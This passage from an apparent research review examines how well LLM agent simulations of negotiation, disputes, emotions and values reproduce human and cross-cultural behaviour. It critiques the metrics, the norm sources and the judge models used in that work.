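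German culture is unlikely to explain why a model loses at tic-tac-toe when playing in German. A similar weakness in Korean could lead a seller to concede more because it bargains badly, not because it is accommodating the buyer. However, the tic-tac-toe result comes from a different model than Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose bargaining skill nobody has measured separately in the two languages.

The experiment shows that a model can reach different deals when the language changes, which matters to anyone who deploys it as a negotiator in several countries. It does not test Korean culture, because the items were still in American cities and priced in dollars, and the prompts did not identify either agent as Korean.

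### Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, January 2026) reports 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. The games paired four models, all now superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the buy-sell game, the agents haggle over a price within a range of 20 units. In the resource exchange, each agent starts with a stock of two goods and can trade.

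| Outcome | English | Hindi | Punjabi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: proposals accepted | 93.1% | 88.3% | 86.7%* | 84.4%* |
| Ultimatum: average first offer | 43.3 | 45.1 | 38.0* | 43.2 |
| Buy-sell: games ending in a deal | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Buy-sell: seller's gain, out of 20 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Exchange: average amount traded | 16.1 | 18.7* | 18.6* | 18.8* |

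An asterisk marks a significant difference from English after correction. The lower first offers in Punjabi and the larger trades in all three Indian languages are moderate effects of about 0.4 standard deviations each. Negotiations in the ultimatum game took about half a turn longer in the Indian languages. The tests treat every game as independent, but the 360 games for each language and game type came from only 12 pairings of models, so the p-values may overstate the certainty of the results.

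The larger trades did not leave the agents better off, although Sinha and colleagues describe them as richer exploration in a cooperative game. In every language, the two sides' average payoffs add up to 60, with each side getting about 30.

Both this study and the Korean one found that language can alter negotiations when the rules stay the same, but the effects differed in direction. Korean led to more deals, whereas Punjabi and Gujarati led to more refusals in the ultimatum game. The Indian languages slightly but not significantly favoured sellers in the buy-sell game, the closest match to the classified ads, where Korean favoured buyers. These results contradict a general claim that models become more agreeable outside English.

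The choice of model also mattered far more than the language in the buy-sell game. In English, GPT-4o gained 19 to 20 of the 20 available units as a seller, while GPT-3.5 gained less than one. Models also differ in how sensitive they are to language. In the repeated games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), GPT-4o was the least consistent across languages and Mistral the most. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, found that the effect of letting agents talk varied with the language, the agents' personalities and the game.

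The Indian experiment partly addresses the worry about translation, because its instructions stayed in English, with one added line telling each agent to speak and bargain only in a given language, such as Hindi. Writing that line in the language's own script did not systematically change the ultimatum results. But the English baseline had no such line, so the comparison with English varies both the language and the presence of a language instruction. A fairer baseline would tell the agents to bargain only in English.

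### Negotiating over values

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, varied the agents' values instead. Their published prompts and dialogues are all in English. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into eight agents, using World Values Survey answers from China, Denmark, Iraq, Mexico, Russia, Spain, Thailand and the United States. If 30 percent of a country's respondents chose an answer, about 30 percent of the training examples for that question expressed it. Pairs of agents then sought a consensus on contentious questions drawn from a set of 457.

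Each agent starts with one or more guidelines, such as "Respect Family Decisions", and gives each a weight. The weights add up to 1. The value of a guideline to an agent is

U = αC + βA + γN,

with α, β and γ in the ratio 5:5:2. C (consistency) is the guideline's similarity to the agent's original position. A (acceptance) is its average similarity to the other agent's guidelines, taking their weights into account. N (novelty) is 1 minus its similarity to the closest of the agent's own earlier guidelines.

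In each round, a program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of weightings that neither agent could improve on by changing only its own. The program then turns the weights into sentences for the agents to read. Each agent looks for gaps in the other's position and drafts new guidelines, and the program adds the best one if it increases the agent's utility. The negotiation ends when neither agent can find a worthwhile addition. This procedure, called Policy-Space Response Oracles, avoids considering every possible guideline at the start.

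The researchers measured consensus with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They calculated each agent's perplexity on the other's statement and counted a negotiation as a success if the difference between the two figures shrank. The success rate was 83.9 percent, compared with 39 to 41 percent for ordinary debate and for a method in which each agent revises its answer alone.

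The measure can count a negotiation as successful even when the agents' statements have become less predictable to each other. Suppose the perplexities are 12 and 8 at the start, and 20 and 19 at the end. The difference falls from 4 to 1, which counts as success, although both perplexities have risen. The average of the two perplexities would be a better measure.

A second measure is the percentage of ten basic values on which an agent's stance (supportive, opposed or neutral) is the same before and after. The average was 56.4 percent with the new method and 50.0 percent with the others. Agents using the new method therefore kept their stance on about 0.6 more values out of ten, but still changed it on more than four.

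Zhang and colleagues also claim that the method is fair. For the United States and Thailand, they plotted the final positions and found them about equally far from both starting points, whereas debate drifted toward the American side. Individual cases can still be lopsided. When the agents discussed whether parents should have full control over a child's upbringing, the English-speaking agent kept a weight of 0.67 on its original principle of personal autonomy, while the African-Islamic agent's weight on family decisions fell from 1 to 0.23. A Nash equilibrium allows this because it requires only that neither side can gain by changing its position alone.

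In another published case, the question was whether leaders should publicly criticise another country's immigration policy. In the two older methods, the English-speaking agent opened by firmly defending such criticism. In the new method, its opening statement already stressed respect for other countries' sovereignty, the principle the two sides eventually agreed on, so part of the apparent progress happened before the negotiation began.

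The agents may also have represented their countries poorly. On Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which normally run from 0 to 100, the Danish agent scored 138 for masculinity and −62 for power distance, the acceptance of inequality in power. The researchers tested seven of the 28 possible pairs of countries. Their results show that the procedure can bring differently trained agents' statements closer together, but are weak evidence that Danes and Iraqis would compromise in the same way.

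### Separating language from culture

Suppose a researcher compares Korean agents speaking Korean with American agents speaking English. Let y(l, c) be the share of deals when the agents speak language l and have cultural identity c. The difference between the two groups is

y(Korean, Korean) − y(English, American)
= [y(Korean, Korean) − y(Korean, American)] + [y(Korean, American) − y(English, American)].

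The first bracket is the effect of identity and the second is the effect of language. If the total is 25 points, all of it could come from language. The researcher can separate the two effects only by also running American agents who speak Korean. Adding Korean agents who speak English would show whether identity has the same effect in both languages.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used this approach for personal advice to users from ten countries. Judge models scored each answer from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). With the stated country held constant, switching from English to the local language lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.14 and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.14, though both changes would narrowly miss significance after correction for testing three models. GPT-5.4's score did not change significantly. In all three models, naming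 the country had a larger effect than changing the language.

Giving a model a native-speaker persona does not have the same effect as having it work in that speaker's language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, had eight models choose how to handle interpersonal conflicts. The models recommended confrontation 34.1 percent of the time in ordinary English, 32.3 percent when answering in English as a native speaker of another language, and 28.8 percent when working in that language.

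A negotiation meant to isolate the effect of culture should change only the identity or values in the prompt, and keep the model, items, private targets, opening positions and language of both speakers the same. The instructions should stay in one language, or, if they are translated, several independent translations should give similar results. Researchers should also check which language the models reason in, since Hakimov and colleagues found that open-weight models reasoned in English even while negotiating in German or Italian.

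For the classified ads, this would mean giving the same Korean-speaking seller a Korean identity in half of the runs and an American one in the other half, while keeping the dollar prices and American cities unchanged. Adding runs with a few invented nationalities would show how much the seller reacts to being given any nationality at all. If it concedes as much under an invented nationality as under the Korean one, its concessions are not a response to Korean identity in particular.

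## How simulated behaviour compares with human behaviour

Even a perfectly controlled version of the Korean sale would show only how a model bargains. Finding out whether Koreans concede more than Americans requires studying Koreans and Americans, or using a simulation that produces the same result as studying them would.

A simulation can match people on one measure but not on another. Averages, such as the share of negotiations that end in a deal, are the easiest to check, but they don't show how much people differ from one another. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the group's average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do, but it chose other numbers much less often than people do. Unusual cases can matter most in conversation, because one person taking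 offence can end it.

Differences between cultures need to be checked separately. Suppose 70 percent of Korean pairs and 50 percent of American pairs would reach a deal, and a simulation gives 60 percent for both. The simulation is only 10 points off for each group, but it shows no difference between them. A simulation can also get the outcome right but the course of the conversation wrong. Two pairs may settle on the same price, one after blunt haggling and the other after a misunderstanding and an apology, and someone studying intercultural communication would care mostly about how they got there.

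Wu, Peng and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies, 14 of which compared their results with human data. All 14 compared averages. Nine also compared spread, and seven of those found less variation in the simulations than among people. The only study of culture in the sample had no human data.

### A corpus of human disputes

In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) collected human conversations of the kind this comparison needs. Between November 2023 and June 2024, they recruited 4,061 people from more than 75 countries through the website Prolific and had them argue by text chat, as buyer and seller, about a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew and thinks the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the item was correct and that all sales were final. Each has read a different version of events and heard that the other posted a damaging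 review.

Before the chat, participants divide 100 points among four issues: the refund, an apology and the two reviews. Their result is

U = Σ wᵢlᵢ,

where wᵢ is the number of points they gave to issue i and lᵢ, from 0 to 1, is how far they got their way on it. A buyer who puts 60 points on the refund and 40 on the apology, and gets half the money back with an apology, earns 30 + 40 = 70 points. The points determine a bonus of up to $3. Because participants set their own priorities, someone who cares more about honour than money can play accordingly.

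If no partner turned up within seven minutes, GPT-4 took the other role, and the participant learned this only afterwards. The published counts give 1,315 same-country pairs, 341 cross-country pairs and 749 disputes with GPT-4. Of the same-country pairs, 826 were American.

About 18 percent of the human disputes ended with someone walking away, although this cost most people money. In an earlier collection of friendly negotiations over camping supplies, only 3.5 percent ended that way. Buyers usually started angrier than sellers. In the disputes that failed, sellers responded angrily and buyers became angrier, but in those that ended in agreement, sellers did not return the anger and buyers calmed down.

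Hale and colleagues used a theory that distinguishes three types of culture. In "dignity" cultures, typical of the West, people see their worth as their own and can ignore an insult. In "honour" cultures, people must defend their worth when insulted. In "face" cultures, typical of East Asia, a person's worth is conferred by others, but retaliating against an insult would damage it further. Participants filled in a questionnaire on these attitudes, and an algorithm grouped countries with similar answers. One group contained the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and another contained Mexico, Poland, Greece and Turkey. Sweden was in a group of its own, which probably reflects its small sample of about a dozen participants more than any real cultural difference. None of the countries with enough participants to group is in East Asia, so the corpus provides little evidence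 about face cultures.

The other cultural result concerns emotion. GPT-4o rated anger, compassion and four other emotions in each message, and the researchers used the ratings to predict how satisfied people felt afterwards. They fitted a statistical model on disputes between Americans and then applied it to other data. The table shows R², the share of the variation in satisfaction that the model explained.

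| Country | Both from this country | Partner from another country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.236 | 0.227 |
| Canada | 0.211 | 0.214 |
| United Kingdom | 0.188 | 0.215 |
| Mexico | 0.137 | 0.170 |
| South Africa | 0.047 | 0.157 |

The American pattern held well in Canada and Britain but hardly at all in disputes between South Africans. Angry words may mean something different to South Africans, or GPT-4o may measure their anger inaccurately. Hale and colleagues think both are probably true, but they had no human ratings of emotion to distinguish between the two explanations. All the participants were also paid, anonymous volunteers playing a role, so even this human benchmark doesn't come from real disputes.

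### Agents in the same dispute

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had pairs of agents act out the jersey dispute and compared the results with 248 of the human conversations. They ran 250 simulations with each of four models, all now superseded. They gave the agents personality traits drawn to match the distribution among the human participants, but no nationality. The study therefore provides evidence about how agents quarrel, but not about whether they could quarrel like Mexicans or South Africans.

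Most of the measures have the form

gap = |average distance between two human dialogues − average distance between a human and a simulated dialogue|.

A gap of zero means simulated dialogues are no further from human ones than human ones are from each other. The exception in the table is the overall level of anger, where the gap is the difference between the two averages.

| | Level of anger | Course of anger | Strategy |
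|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference value | 0.286 | 0.86 | 0.127 |
| Gap: GPT-4.1 | 0.183 | 0.195 | 0.103 |
| Gap: GPT-4.1 mini | 0.186 | 0.465 | 0.125 |
| Gap: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.212 | 0.345 | 0.102 |
| Gap: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.367 | 0.363 | 0.018 |

All four models expressed more anger than people did. Claude expressed more than twice as much as people, which is surprising because it almost never walked away from a dispute. Its mix of threats, appeals to rules, facts and offers was still by far the closest to the human mix. Gemini walked away from 53 percent of its disputes, so a researcher's estimate of how often such disputes break down would depend heavily on whether they used Gemini or Claude.

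The gap measure does not always detect when agents vary less than people. Suppose half of all people show no anger (0) and half show the maximum (1). Two people picked at random then differ by 0.5 on average. A model that always shows exactly 0.5 also differs from every person by 0.5, so its gap is zero, even though it never varies and matches no one. Kwon and colleagues examined spread separately for anger and found that the agents varied less than people. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human spread.

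In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (February 2026), Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, from the same group, tested whether personality has the same effects in agents as in people. They had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash play the dispute and compared the results with the same 248 human conversations. Agreeable agents ended up with fewer points in all three models, whereas no trait predicted the score among people. Neurotic human participants were less likely to be the one who accepted an offer, but none of the models showed this effect.

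The human pattern is itself unreliable, though. The researchers tested ten traits (five for each side) against nine outcomes, which makes 90 tests. Four or five of these would be expected to come out significant by chance, and seven did, so failing to reproduce those seven results is weak evidence against the models. Stronger evidence is that agreeableness lowered the score in every model, while the human data show no effect that regular. An agreeable person can still want their money back, but an agent seems to treat an adjective in its prompt as an instruction.

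The study's results on how the dispute unfolded don't depend on personality. People began by establishing facts, such as what the website had said, and then moved on to their needs, proposals and concessions. Gemini and GPT-4o mini began with proposals and hardly changed approach during the dispute. Only Claude started somewhat as people did. Agents also made concessions earlier than people did. When one side turned hostile, people sometimes retaliated and sometimes de-escalated, while GPT-4o mini tended to escalate and Claude nearly always de-escalated.

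An equivalent study for culture would give the agents nationalities and compare them with people of those nationalities. A limited search found no study that compares simulated intercultural conversations with recorded ones for the same pairs of cultures. *KODIS* has the nearest human data, but few disputes for any one combination of nationalities. Only 62 Mexicans took part in mixed pairs, so there are at most 62 disputes between a Mexican and an American. If 18 percent of those failed, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. A sample of that size could show that a model that walks away half the time differs from people, but it couldn't confirm a subtle cultural difference.

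### Conversations that go too smoothly

The tone of simulated conversation differs from that of human conversation even when nobody is quarrelling. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) took 300 extracts from real business, academic and government meetings and public debates. They gave a model a summary of each conversation and its last 30 turns, had it write the next 30 for all the participants, and compared the result with what the people said next.

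The CoCoEval framework covers ten kinds of behaviour that chatbot designers try to remove, including contradicting oneself, misunderstanding, repeating, interrupting, wandering off topic, dodging a question and being unclear. A judge model, o4-mini, counts these turn by turn and rates each conversation from 1 to 10 for consistency and collaborativeness. The ratings below are for models that wrote one turn at a time.

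| Source of the conversation | Consistency | Collaborativeness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.1, plain prompt | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, plain prompt | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompt lists the ten behaviours | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1, prompt lists the ten behaviours | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompt lists the ten behaviours | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on human conversations | 5.3 | 5.7 |

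With a plain prompt, the models' conversations were far too orderly. The second prompt told the models to include the ten behaviours about as often as they occurred in the preceding turns, but GPT-4.1 and Claude produced them far too often. A model could also match the average human rating without behaving like the human speakers. The trained version of GPT-4.1 got ratings almost identical to the human ones by repeating itself. In one extract, the participants in a design meeting do little except tell each other "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay". GPT-5.1 with the second prompt also scored near the human level, partly because its characters kept misunderstanding one another in the same way.

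The counts of individual behaviours are rough. In a sample also annotated by people, o4-mini found 42 unclear turns, compared with the annotators' average of about 10, and 12 interruptions, compared with their 33. The annotators hardly agreed with each other about what counted as a misunderstanding. Still, an error of this size by o4-mini as judge is unlikely to explain the difference between 5 and 9 in the overall ratings, on which it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

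Kamoi and colleagues used only English conversations and did not study culture. Their result matters to cultural simulations because several of the ten behaviours are common in intercultural encounters. For example, a person may dodge a question as a polite refusal, or misunderstand a remark that the other person can then clarify. A simulation in which agents always understand each other leaves out the difficulty it is meant to study.

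Two other comparisons are consistent with these findings. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, successive messages were more alike in simulated chats than in two collections of human chats. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) shows how one unrealistic speaker changes the other's behaviour. Simulated clients explained their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than people playing the same role. The counsellors responded by reflecting the facts back and did less to guide the conversation. Similarly, the real users who struggled with the shopping tasks had given their assistant more to sort out than simulated users did.

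### Emotional reactions in different cultures

Researchers have tested cultural differences more directly by asking agents to answer questions alone. These tests are easier than a conversation, so an agent that can't reproduce how two populations feel about a situation is unlikely to reproduce how their members would talk to each other about it.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, started from laboratory studies in Germany, Hong Kong and Beijing. There, people had faced pointless delay or paperwork while software analysed their facial expressions. The researchers gave 200 agents per region a detailed persona, cultural values based on Hofstede's figures and a prompt in the appropriate language, and asked how strongly they would feel each emotion. They then compared the three strongest emotions using

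overlap = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|,

the number of emotions on both the human list H and the model's list M, divided by the number on either. Three matches give 1, two give 2/4 = 0.5 and one gives 1/5 = 0.2.

GPT-5 scored 1.00 for Germany and 0.20 for mainland China. Reactions in Hong Kong were too even to yield a top three. In the control condition, agents with no persona or nationality, prompted in English, also scored high for Germany, at 0.93 with GPT-5 and 1.00 with GPT-4o. This suggests that the gap between Germany and mainland China doesn't reflect better knowledge of Germans than of Chinese people. The German top three was anger, frustration and confusion, which may just be the emotions that a model associates with red tape. The top three in mainland China was fear, surprise and anger. An agent that gave the German answer there would also score 0.20, because the lists share only anger.

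No model ranked fear among the top three emotions for mainland China. With Gemini 3 Pro, the cultural persona even lowered the overlap from 0.42 to 0.10. But the study covers a single university scenario, and it compares emotions that software detected in people's faces with emotions that a model reported in text. A person whose face shows fear might well report annoyance, and the software may be more accurate for some populations than for others. The failure on fear is a reason to doubt the simulation and, to some extent, the benchmark.

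*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used the same questionnaire for humans and simulations, so the two tasks were more closely matched. In the human study, 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated on a scale from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express "engaging" emotions, which tie people together (such as friendly feelings and guilt), more strongly than "disengaging" ones, which assert the individual (such as pride and frustration). European Americans said the reverse.

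The researchers gave the questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, with personas from the United States, Mexico and Chile. All six rated engaging emotions higher for every persona. This matches how Latin Americans respond, but not European Americans, who probably dominate the models' training data. As with red tape, a correct result for one culture may only mean that the culture happens to resemble the model's usual behaviour. Companies train chatbots to be warm, which may explain the error for European Americans.

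The models' answers were also bunched together. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured spread with the effective number of answers,

N = exp(−Σ p log p),

where p is the share of responses at each point on the scale. If everyone answers 5, N is 1. If half answer 5 and half answer 6, it is 2, and if responses are spread evenly over the whole scale, it is 6. For the United States, N was 4.94 among people and averaged 2.79 among the models. For Mexico and Chile it was 5.26 among people and about 3.3 among the models. Part of this difference is built into the method, since the human figure comes from hundreds of different people and the models' figure from asking one short persona the same question 190 times. More varied personas might narrow it. Raising the temperature mostly did not, and where it did make the answers more varied, they moved no closer to the human pattern.

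The language and format of the questions also affected the results. Prompting the Latin American personas in English instead of Spanish improved the match with people. When the models had to choose between two emotions instead of rating each one, Gemini narrowly gave the human answer for European Americans, but the other five models still did not. Across all the ratings, the models correlated with one another at 0.72 and with people at only 0.47, so agreement between two models is poor evidence that either is right about people.

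### How far apart the cultures are

In a simulation with several cultures, one can also ask whether the agents differ from one another as much as the cultures do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, call this value diversity. Five agents, from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey. The distance between two agents with answers x and y is

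d(x, y) = √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²,

where Δₖ is the largest possible difference on question k. Diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents, multiplied by 100.

For example, suppose three agents answer two questions on a scale from 1 to 4, so that each Δ is 3 and the denominator is √18 = 4.24. The Brazilian agent answers (1, 2), the Mexican (2, 2) and the Chinese (4, 3). The distance is √1/4.24 = 0.24 between the Brazilian and Mexican agents, √10/4.24 = 0.75 between the Brazilian and Chinese agents, and √5/4.24 = 0.53 between the Mexican and Chinese agents. The average distance, multiplied by 100, gives a diversity of 50.3. If the Chinese agent then moves toward the others by changing its first answer from 4 to 3, diversity falls to 36.5.

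When a single model played all five agents, the best score was 36.12, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with a human reference of 44.07. Newer models did not generally score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, below the older GPT-5 mini at 31.43. Assigning different models to different countries raised the maximum by only 1.65 points, even after researchers tried all 1.89 million combinations. Letting the agents see one another's answers lowered diversity by an average of 1.27 points across the six models tested, a milder form of the conformity that GPT-3.5 agents showed in open discussion.

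The human figure uses the majority answer in each country, so it measures how far apart the countries' typical answers are but doesn't measure disagreement among Brazilians or among Nigerians. It can also exaggerate the difference between countries. If 52 percent of one country and 48 percent of another choose "agree" over "disagree", the two populations answer almost identically, but their majority answers are opposite.

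A higher diversity score is not always better, since agents that answered four-point questions at random would score about 53, more than the human reference. Xu and colleagues found that repeated sampling alone produced between 7 and 15 points of diversity, so some of Gemini's 36 may be noise. They also measured how closely each agent matched its own country, and across the 18 models this had almost no correlation with diversity (−0.12). Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents were the most varied but matched their countries relatively poorly, while Grok 3's agents matched well but resembled one another. None of the models did well on both measures, as a simulation of several cultures must.

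### When a simulation is evidence about people

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines whether researchers may use a model in place of people once it has passed some of these tests. It collects the checks that researchers offer as proof. Some compare the direction or size of effects with human results. Others test whether a model predicts individual answers, whether readers can tell its text from a person's, whether it behaves as economic theory predicts, or whether experts find the results plausible. A few researchers have compared a model's internal activity with brain scans.

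Some of these checks are much stronger than others. Models often follow economic theory more closely than people do, so agreement with theory can be a sign that they are poor stand-ins for people. If readers can't tell a simulated transcript from a real one, that transcript is convincing, but readers judging one transcript at a time wouldn't notice if a thousand of them were alike. Predicting individuals' answers is a much harder test. In one study, agents built from long interviews with about 1,000 people reproduced their survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

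Hullman and colleagues' main objection applies even to a model that passes validation. Researchers usually validate a model on one set of questions and then use it on another, a strategy called validate-then-simulate. This works only if the validation questions were not in the training data, since the model may otherwise remember the results, and if the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare. Errors that differ between groups distort the comparison, which can happen when ranking assistants. High accuracy does not prevent this. In one demonstration, labels that were 90 percent accurate biased an estimate by about 30 percent.

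The second condition is most likely to fail in comparisons between cultures. The red-tape and social-emotion studies both found models that fitted one culture but not the other, so the error depended on culture. Sensitive topics may make the problem worse. In a replication of 156 experiments from psychology and management, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent when the studies involved subjects such as race and gender.

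Statistical calibration avoids the problem by keeping some people in the study. One version estimates an average as

θ = H − λ(S₁ − S₂),

where H is the average among the human participants, S₁ is the model's average when it simulates those same participants, and S₂ is its average over a much larger simulated sample from the same population. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Say 18 percent of 100 human pairs walk away from a dispute. The model predicts 40 percent for those 100 pairs and 44 percent for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 18 − (40 − 44) = 22 percent. The model's large overestimate cancels out, and what remains is its indication that the 100 pairs were a little more peaceable than most.

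The method is sound, but it has only slightly reduced the amount of human data needed. In one application, adding 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions provided at most as much information as 11,275 human decisions would. Researchers comparing cultures would also need human participants from each culture, although simulation was meant to replace them.

### The case for exploratory use

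Researchers can also run a simulation first and then test what it suggests with human participants. Hullman and colleagues call this simulate-then-validate, and it requires much less of the model. A researcher could run the jersey dispute with agents and find that an instruction is ambiguous, that one role has no reason to compromise, or that the chat needs more than eight messages. A mistake at this stage wastes some effort but doesn't result in a published false claim about Mexicans.

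Wu, Peng and colleagues argue more broadly that agents with too little variety can still suggest how a social pattern arises, provided that the claim is limited to the general pattern and leaves out exact percentages and individual life stories. If the agents' average behaviour is also wrong, the researchers think even the pattern is suspect. Social scientists have long learned from models that resemble no real place. In the 1970s, for example, the economist Thomas Schelling used a few simple rules to show that mild preferences about one's neighbours can produce a sharply segregated town.

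Simulation is less reliable for choosing which hypotheses to pursue. In the replication of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the effects found in people, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. If 20 of 100 conceivable cultural differences were real, simulation at those rates would produce about 16 of them and 66 of the other 80. Only a fifth of the differences it suggested would be real, the same as picking at random. This is the worst case, since the two percentages are maximums and some effects that were absent in the human samples may be real. Models seem to do better with large effects. In another set of simulated social situations, they predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller ones.

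The Korean sale is a good candidate for comparison with human behaviour because it suggests that sellers concede more in Korean. Bilingual Koreans could haggle over the same 12 listings, half in English and half in Korean, with the same private target prices. If the human sellers also conceded more in Korean, the simulation would have revealed something useful about people. Otherwise, the effect would be specific to Gemini.

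## Whether the norms and the automatic judges can be trusted

Researchers could check the simulated prices against the prices bilingual Koreans reach when haggling over the same 12 listings, but they have no similar outside check for a manners score. That score depends on a written norm that someone collected and on a judge model used to assess whether a conversation followed it. An error in either can change the score even if the evaluated agent behaves the same way.

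### Who wrote the norms

The four simulations that most directly score cultural behaviour take their norms from only a few sources. Wu and colleagues used the Cultural Atlas, which they say community experts validated. Liu and colleagues used CultureBank and *CultureForest*, whose norms also come from the Atlas. Pham and colleagues used CultureBank alone. The 962 taboos in *CultureConverse* come from the Atlas, Japanese travel and culture websites, the archives of Singapore's National Library Board, and 103 entries in *NormAd*, whose stories are also based on the Atlas.

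Agreement between these tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If the Atlas is wrong about a Japanese custom, a model that behaves correctly could lose points in three of the tests.

The Atlas contains advice for outsiders. One entry in *SocialCC* is a warning against serving pork to "your Saudi counterpart", and one of the New Zealand norms is to return a joke where possible. Such advice suits a test of accommodation but is less suitable for a test of enactment, because a guide for visitors is likely to leave out what locals never have to explain to each other. Many of the norms also concern business, which is why 90 percent of Liu and colleagues' partner characters are between 25 and 54 years old. Fewer than 1 percent are 65 or older, although the test includes rules about respect for seniors.

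Some entries describe people without specifying what a visitor should do, such as Stacey's norm that New Zealanders are casual but direct and the Chinese norm about food as medicine. The judge has to decide for itself how a learner could demonstrate such a norm.

According to *CultureConverse*, CultureBank contains about 12,000 descriptions of cultural behaviour from TikTok and 11,000 from Reddit. Posts can capture habits that no reference work would record, but people tend to post about what surprised or annoyed them, and some of them may be tourists. Pham and colleagues call the norms high-quality and human-annotated, but warn that any such collection can be incomplete, contested or biased toward its contributors. Liu and colleagues argue that their source norms needed no further validation because they came from humans, but a human origin shows only that somebody believed in the norm,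 not that it is widely shared.

Pham and colleagues' counts for the eleven nationalities in their simulated town add up to 23,798 norms, slightly more than *CultureConverse* reports for all of CultureBank, which covers the world. Some norms must therefore have counted more than once, or the matching of norms to nationalities must have been very loose. The difference matters because the verifier treats every listed norm as binding on the resident.

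A scenario's source can also affect its difficulty. In Liu and colleagues' test, a scenario built from CultureBank has one norm, while Stacey's scenario, built from *CultureForest*, has three, and the learner must satisfy all of them. If a learner has a 60 percent chance of satisfying any one norm, it succeeds 60 percent of the time with one norm and about 22 percent of the time (0.6³) with three. A country with more three-norm scenarios would therefore look harder, whatever its customs. Liu and colleagues do not break down their results by source.

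### Values that four in five people share

The World Values Survey has an advantage over both collections because it shows how many people hold a view. Wu and colleagues used its seventh wave, in which more than 129,000 people in 64 countries answered up to 259 questions between 2017 and 2022. They kept a question for a given country only if more than 80 percent of respondents there agreed with the statement. This sensibly avoids marking a model wrong on a question that divides the country. The number of questions is given as 24 in the main text and 21 in the appendix, but the published list has 20.

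Even so, if exactly 80 percent of a population holds a view, two people picked at random will disagree about it 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time. One in five real people in a scenario character's position might honestly say the opposite of what the judge expects.

The wording of the statements can also exaggerate the consensus. Wu and colleagues' chart of sample responses divides them into "agree" and "disagree", but many of their value statements say that people "strongly agree". Suppose 20 percent of a country strongly agrees with a statement and another 62 percent agrees. If the researchers applied their rule to the combined figure, the country would pass with 82 percent, and the agent would have to express strong agreement that only 20 percent of the population shares.

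A more basic problem is that a widely shared opinion is not a cultural norm in the sense of an expectation about behaviour. Most people in a country may think that immigration increases crime without expecting anyone to say so over lunch. An agent that doesn't go along with the opinion has not necessarily been rude, but its behaviour score depends on whether it acts in line with that opinion. Survey questions about what people expect of one another would fit the score better.

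### What a country label leaves out

Wu, Liu, Pham and their colleagues all attach norms to countries or nationalities. Liu and colleagues say they had to follow their sources in this, and that it makes comparison easier. Pham and colleagues call nationality a simplifying proxy, and acknowledge that their norms may miss variation within a culture and the experience of people living abroad. Missing the experience of people living abroad would be awkward in a town modelled on Melbourne, where most people with Scottish ancestry were born in Australia.

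The judge's criteria can leave out something important, as one published *SocialCC* scene shows. Emily, from Brazil, is in hospital and refuses a blood transfusion because she is a Jehovah's Witness. Her friends discuss what flowers to bring and whether it is acceptable to forgo treatment for religious reasons. The judge's two criteria are that Brazilians associate purple orchids with mourning and that Czechs, like the friend being tested, do not think religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Neither criterion covers what a Jehovah's Witness would find respectful, although Emily's religion probably matters more to her than either of them.

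Dev and colleagues object to benchmarks that reduce culture to isolated data points. Their framework includes representational richness, the ability to convey the variety within a culture instead of one uniform picture. A test that accepts only one custom per country can't measure this ability, and may penalise an agent for mentioning that some people there do things differently.

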